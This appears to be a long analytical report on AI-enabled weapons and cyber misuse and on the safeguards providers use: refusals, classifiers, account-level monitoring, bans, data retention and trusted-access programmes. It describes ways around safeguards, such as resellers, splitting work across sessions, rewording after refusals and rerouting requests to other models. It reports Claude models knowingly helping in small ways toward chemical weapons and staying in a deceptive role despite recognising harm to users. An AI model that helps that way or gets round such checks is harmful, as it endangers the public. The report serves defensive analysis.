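History also suggests that dangerous intent isn't spread evenly. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had scientifically trained members in its biological programme. US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. State programmes can hire experts, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

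Defenders of beginner trials can reply that expert uplift is a poor warning sign because it also makes a model useful for medicine. A threshold based only on whether biologists work faster would restrict almost every good AI research assistant. Expert gains also don't guarantee that beginners will succeed, since they may still lack the manual skills.

Separating timing from scale makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Suppose that experts in the invented country succeed 15% of the time and beginners 0.01% of the time, so that each group is expected to produce 0.03 successful attacks. If AI doubles the experts' chance, it adds another 0.03. If it later raises the beginners' chance to 0.1%, it adds 0.27. The increase among experts would give earlier warning because it comes first, but the increase among beginners would add more to the total risk.

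Developers therefore need both measurements. To study experts, researchers could give each one two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results. They would need to make sure that what people learn in one task doesn't help them with the other. They should measure performance on specific difficult steps as well as speed, to distinguish dangerous help from help that only speeds up paperwork.

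### Agents and conventional weapons in the frameworks

Most frameworks treat agentic use as a way to increase a model's capability and don't give it a separate threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for testing models with suitable scaffolds and sets alert levels meant to warn developers before a model reaches a threshold. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should also test models with realistic tools and scaffolds. OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses agentic use more explicitly, since a model can reach "Critical", the level above "High", by carrying out the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention.

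An unchanged model can cross a threshold when it is given a better scaffold, so developers would have to repeat the tests when the tools improve as well as when they release a new model.

None of these frameworks has a separate threshold for conventional weapons. The European code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers must also look for other serious risks, which could include help with drones or missiles, but the code doesn't specify how much help would be too much.

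Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for automated research that names weapons development among the fields it covers. The threshold applies to AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet it because the model could not replace the company's own researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. Both criteria concern AI research, so they are a poor measure of how much a model helps with a guidance program.

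The same threshold later led to another dispute over inconclusive evidence. In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz cites an estimate that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argues that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling and should have treated the threshold as crossed. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy covers acceleration that it "observes or expects", so the company can act before the evidence is conclusive.

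Even that forward-looking rule would not cover most of the conventional weapons work described earlier. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of ordinary software engineers, which a model can do long before it can replace a top-tier research team. A threshold for such cases could depend on whether an agent lets a small group build and test guidance software that the group could not otherwise have produced. Developers would then need a comparison with unaided engineers, which the published drone tests lack.

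## Which safeguards work when misuse is spread over many steps

A developer that decides to restrict a model has to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones while people are working on them. Agents make this harder because one project can consist of thousands of requests, most of which look like ordinary engineering work. The table lists the main safeguards in the order they apply to a request.

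| Safeguard | Evidence it uses | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access check | Location, identity, employer | Who may use which model | People can borrow, steal or invent an identity |
| The model's own refusal | The conversation and any files the model has open | Whether to help with this request | The purpose may appear nowhere in them |
| Classifier | A request or an answer, read by a separate model | Allow, block, or pass to a weaker model | Harmful and harmless work can look the same |
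| Account-level monitoring | Activity over days or weeks | Which accounts need a closer look | It needs stored data, and one account may serve many people |
| Investigation and ban | Whole conversations, network records, outside intelligence | Whether to close accounts and warn others | It takes time, and banned users come back |

Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each of the five missed half of all dangerous projects, about 3% would get past all five (0.5^5). But refusals, classifiers and account-level monitoring all depend heavily on what the user writes. Someone who has hidden a project's purpose from one of them has probably hidden it from the others too, so more than 3% would get through.

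### Checks before the first request

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries and blocks connections from them. In all five of the biology cases it published in September, the users got around this block. Some used resellers, who open accounts and sell access to them. Anthropic reports that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The orthopoxvirus grant application took up about an hour of that traffic.

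An account therefore does not reliably identify a person, which complicates every later safeguard. Accounts can also be stolen. In one of the cyber cases, criminals used an access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the attacks would have appeared to be the work of an innocent customer.

Location checks probably deter casual users, but they only add cost and delay for a determined group. Checks on identity and employer are stronger but also turn away more harmless people, so developers mostly reserve them for their models' most dangerous capabilities.

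### What the model refuses

Training models to refuse harmful requests works best when the harm is obvious. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware. Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent once the user split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions.

Even a 90% refusal rate provides less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, but the user can change the request. In RAND's tests of biological tools, some models that had declined to help offered to do so if the user described a harmless purpose.

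Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a February finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, where a model operates a computer as a person would. Anthropic's examples included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development".

A better view of the project might stop a model from helping when the purpose is hidden. The models that helped "knowingly" already had that information, which suggests that refusals learned in conversation do not always carry over to actions. Something similar happened in a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play thousands of invented people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

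The February finding has limits. Anthropic described the help as small and has since replaced both models. "Elevated" is also a comparison, so it doesn't show how often the models helped. But anyone testing refusals should still test them in the setting where people will use the model, because a good score in chat may not hold for an agent.

### Classifiers and the fallback model

A classifier can block a request even when the main model would not refuse it. Anthropic writes rules describing allowed and restricted biology, produces training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on those examples. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, which by August was Opus 5.

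The developer has to decide which requests to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, and when Fable 5 came out in June, that margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said the fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions, including those about chemistry and cybersecurity. That average is low because most people never ask about these subjects, but a virologist could have triggered the fallback all day. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

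In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. It did not say how many dangerous requests each version missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection.

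The best public evidence that classifiers can keep working over a long project comes from the bird flu researcher, whose work they confined to two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks. This is a success if the researcher had nowhere else to go. In the chikungunya case, though, the developers of the virologists' platform had another company's model handle requests that Claude would refuse. Before release, they tested the system to check that none of these requests reached Claude. One company's classifier may therefore only move the work to whichever company has the weakest one.

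A fallback also protects only to the extent that the second model is less capable. Opus 5, which answers the virology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer, drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Its classifier let that request through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The classifier was designed to let projects like the two toxin projects through, because it covers known weapons and these researchers were designing new molecules, largely for medical purposes. A stricter rule would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked people looking for painkillers in snake venom. Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because a person's intent can't be reliably inferred from the text of a request.

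In 2026, Anthropic introduced classifiers for conventional weapons, covering high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its September report gives no error rates for them. Requests about explosives are probably easier to classify, since few people outside mining, demolition and the military need help with them. Requests for software that steadies a vehicle in flight are much harder to classify, because civilian drones need it too.

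### Why a single message is weak evidence

The hobbyist from the first example wants her model aircraft to hold its course in a side wind. The rocket group in Yemen wanted something similar, and good answers to the two requests might look much the same. In the Moscow procurement case, each request was for a price, a tender document or a supplier's address, and Anthropic notes that each seemed mundane. The instructions behind the fake dating apps read like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money.

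People can also divide work so that no single session shows its purpose, as the actors in Anthropic's weapons cases did. But honest engineers also work in pieces, so a classifier that treats fragments as suspicious will flag nearly everyone.

A developer can try to catch more of these requests by making the classifier more sensitive, but false alarms then accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless message with probability f, a harmless user who sends n messages has a chance of at least one flag of

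1 − (1 − f)^n

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, a user who sends 10 harmless messages has a 1% chance of being flagged at least once. The chance rises to 10% for 100 messages and 63% for 1,000. To keep it at 1% for 1,000 messages, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless message in 100,000.

Agents send messages much faster than people do. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues sent an average of 23 messages a day, so they would have needed about six weeks to send 1,000. An agent that calls its model 200 times in an evening makes 1,000 calls in five evenings. An error rate that is acceptable for a chatbot can therefore be unworkable for an agent, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

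Malicious users are also rare, so a single flag is very weak evidence that a person is malicious. Suppose a million harmless people and 100 malicious ones each send 1,000 messages. The classifier will wrongly flag about 632,000 of the harmless people at least once. Even if it flags all 100 malicious users, only about one in 6,300 flagged accounts will be malicious. Spending five minutes checking each flagged account would take around 53,000 hours.

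### Combining evidence across an account

Counting an account's flags works much better than reacting to the first one. Suppose the classifier has a poor detection rate, flagging only 1% of malicious users' messages, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users' messages. Over 1,000 messages, a harmless user collects one flag on average and a malicious user collects ten. The table shows what happens if reviewers look only at accounts with at least six flags.

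| Rule for review | Harmless accounts reviewed | Malicious accounts reviewed | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | About 632,000 | 100 | 1 in 6,300 |
| At least six flags | About 590 | 93 | 1 in 7 |
| At least six flags, with 1,000 virologists among the harmless users | About 1,520 | 93 | 1 in 17 |

A classifier that misses 99% of malicious messages can still find 93% of malicious accounts, which is the main argument for account-level monitoring of agents. The long series of requests produces many false alarms, but it also gives the monitor much more evidence.

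In the first two rows, false alarms are random, but real ones cluster on people whose subject sounds dangerous. The last row covers the case where the classifier flags 1,000 harmless virologists as often as it flags malicious users. The virologists then outnumber the malicious accounts by ten to one, and the method fails because more messages will never separate the two groups.

Reviewers then need a different kind of evidence, such as who the user is, whether the stated purpose fits the work, and whether the account is connected to others. Each piece multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that evidence is among malicious users than among harmless ones. With 100 malicious users among a million harmless ones, the odds start at 1 to 10,000. Three independent signals, each ten times as common among malicious users, raise the odds to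 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, and a fourth makes them even.

Independence matters as much for these signals as it did for retries. A harmless scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable might need both a hidden location and an anonymous email address just to log in. Counting these as two separate signals would make that scientist look far more dangerous than the evidence justifies.

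*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes one way to combine evidence of cyber misuse into a score from 0 to 100. The score is based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or possible impact. The calculation uses the user's activity in chat, in Claude Code and through programs that call the model directly, along with classifier results and outside intelligence.

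The score adds the three signals because Guru and colleagues want to know which users deserve attention. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Suppose a user with clear malicious intent has built working malware but has no known victim yet. If each signal ran from 0 to 1, multiplying 1, 1 and 0 would give a score of zero, while adding them with equal weight would give 67 out of 100. A beginner who accidentally makes a self-spreading program, meaning no harm, also gets a high score, and Guru and colleagues want to find that case too.

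Adding has drawbacks, which they acknowledge. The score measures how concerning a case is, not the probability of a successful attack. It also can't justify a ban by itself, because a highly skilled security researcher with no bad intent could score higher than an incompetent criminal.

Guru and colleagues applied the score to the 832 banned cyber accounts. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. The number of attack techniques a user tried had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill predicted the score little better. The highest scores went to people who used Claude inside a network they had already broken into. The 54 users it helped move between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.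 Some of that gap may come from the way the score is calculated, because it counts impact.

Agentic use may not be a useful warning sign for providers in itself. About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code, but people who used only chat, only a direct connection or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users. It stood out because its agent linked the techniques together and carried them out with little human involvement. Anthropic is now developing signals for that pattern, such as long runs of actions without human involvement and the AI choosing its next target alone.

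The study covers only banned accounts, so it can't show how many innocent security testers would get the same scores. Nobody outside Anthropic therefore knows how well the score would detect misuse. A similar score for biology or conventional weapons would be harder to build, because harmless experts are harder to tell apart from dangerous ones and there may be no victims to count until it is too late to prevent harm.

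### Investigations and bans

A classifier's flag can be more useful for starting an investigation than for blocking a request. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the grant application, so the immediate danger was over. Investigators still pursued the case because a military research institute was to do the work. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude and other American models, which no classifier reading a single request could have discovered.

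Closing the accounts had less effect. Anthropic banned them in May, worked with partners to take down the resellers' networks and told other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. Each ban still interrupts an operator's work and takes time and money to get around, even if it doesn't keep the operator out.

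Investigators can also disagree after reading all the material. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed the biology cases before Anthropic published them and, according to The New York Times, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. If specialists with the case material reach such different conclusions, a better classifier will not settle what the scientists intended, because the missing evidence is in the laboratory and the institution behind it.

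An investigation can also harm innocent people. Most of the accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team had done only ordinary freelance work. A shared office or internet connection could also link the accounts of people who have nothing to do with each other.

### Keeping the records that monitoring needs

None of this works if the provider deletes each conversation as soon as the model has answered. Many businesses want this arrangement, called zero data retention, and have it written into their contracts. Real-time classifiers can still run on such traffic, but nobody can review the conversations together afterwards. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its customers kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

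Forrester reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, overriding customers' existing zero-retention agreements. The company promised not to train on the stored data and to log any access by its staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as it stood in late November, still sets a default of at least 30 days for all Fable and Mythos models, on the grounds that some misuse shows up only across many requests. But eligible customers can now temporarily use Fable models without retention in their own internal applications.

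The storage rule does not cover much of the misuse described so far. It applies only to Fable and Mythos, while all the weapons and biology cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Eligible customers can keep using these earlier models without any retention. Thirty days is also short for a weapons project, since the Russian team worked on its drones for up to three and a half months. Anthropic can keep data longer for a safety investigation, but something has to arouse suspicion before the first month's records are deleted.

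Storing conversations also creates risks. A law firm's conversations may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain patients' safety reports. Thirty days of conversations from thousands of customers would be valuable to a thief, and the great majority of the people in them have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a system that stores conversation records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them. The company developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic's staff do not review the conversations, and firms in regulated industries already have employees with clearance to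 see such material.

Having customers keep their own records and review their own alarms should suit a bank that wants to know if one of its traders is misusing an agent. It offers little protection against a dishonest customer, because the people reviewing the alarms would be the people causing them. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. It is also unclear how easily investigators could connect the parts of a project that runs through several customers, each holding its own records.

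### Trusted access

If a provider can't tell a request's purpose from its text, it can ask for evidence about the user. Trusted access gives sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It also makes the remaining users easier to monitor. In the invented example, moving the 1,000 virologists to verified accounts with separate rules would bring the malicious share of reviewed accounts back from 1 in 17 to 1 in 7.

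Anthropic's strongest current model for this work is Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the public Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the model to vetted life scientists and computer security teams through two verification programmes. On one test of agentic scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce performance very little on general scientific work, but a professional virologist would notice a much larger difference.

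OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its ordinary models, while GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, has a separate application. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that the June version improved at troubleshooting laboratory work and that OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
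|---|---|---|
| Biology on general models | Life Sciences Verification Program: Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards | Trusted Access for Biology Research: OpenAI's mainline models |
| Specialised biology model | None; Mythos serves this purpose | GPT-Rosalind, in research preview for eligible institutions |
| Who can apply | Life science professionals and organisations that pass vetting | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission |
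| Published safeguards on use | 30 days of data storage by default for Mythos models | Approved uses only, controls against insider misuse, and notice of any misuse within 24 hours |
| Support for defensive work | Cyber Verification Program for security teams | Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for access by selected developers and governments |

In their public terms, Anthropic relies more on its own monitoring and OpenAI relies more on the customer's. OpenAI's applicants must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and they accept that OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks it necessary. They must also cover losses from uses that break the terms, which gives a university's lawyers a reason to pay attention to who has access. These duties would help most against an employee acting alone and least if the whole institution were working on a weapon.

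Verifying a user's identity doesn't guarantee good intentions. US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a biodefence researcher, and someone with the same job would be a natural candidate for trusted access. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases also seem to have had real posts and laboratories. Verification does tell investigators who the user is and which institution to question, and it means the user has something to lose. But it has to come with monitoring, because vetted users get more dangerous help than anonymous ones.

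The programmes can shut out people who deserve access, such as an independent researcher or a small company with no insider-threat officer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes less restricted access for selected institutions, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI limits this access to institutions that already have a service agreement with it. For defensive work, it removes the cost as well as some restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines among the supported applications.

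Competition is another concern. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built its own wet lab and intends to run early-stage drug programmes. Anthropic also decides which outside biologists may use its best models without restrictions. There is no evidence that it has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but an applicant has little way of finding out. An independent appeals body would reduce the problem.

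### Beyond the provider's reach

Every safeguard so far depends on the provider running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account to monitor or ban, and can remove any separate classifier from the software. Current open models do worse than the best closed ones on the harder drone tasks, but RAND's agents managed basic steps with biological design tools about equally well with open and closed models.

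The abilities of closed models, but not their safeguards, can also pass to open models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, did this to Claude without permission. Its research found that such copying can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little on those subjects. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so this claim especially needs independent tests.

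Banning a user doesn't take away what an agent has already made for them, such as the Yemeni group's offline toolkit. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so closing his account stopped further design work but left the system running. Early detection therefore matters more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent's user may keep a working program.

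Physical controls apply later, when someone tries to obtain materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way no matter which AI the customer used, if any. However, a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another, and agents in *ABC-Bench* had some success at getting orders past such checks. Suppliers can update their checks in response.

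Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive goods across borders. The Moscow procurement manager used Claude to look for ways around European controls, and he acknowledged in his briefings that direct supply was blocked. The agents made his paperwork easier, but customs officers and banks can catch such a purchase without seeing a conversation with an AI. Controls on goods have less effect on work that stays on a computer, because they apply only when someone has something to ship. This limits their use even for work related to controlled substances, such as one toxin researcher's work on molecules derived from toxins on the Australia Group's list, which dozens of countries use to coordinate their export controls.

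Governments can also restrict the model itself. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Mythos 5, which it restored to a set of American organisations after the government approved. Such restrictions can quickly cut off a hosted model but don't affect copies of an open one.

Controls on the physical steps are useful against long projects because they limit how much a better agent can raise the chance of success. In the invented seven-step project, three tries at each computer step gave a 4.5% chance of finishing. If screening and export controls cut the physical step's chance of success from 10% to 5%, the total falls to about 2.2%. An agent would then have to complete all the computer steps about 90% of the time, instead of 45%, to bring the total back to 4.5%. Even an agent that never failed at them could not raise it above 5%.
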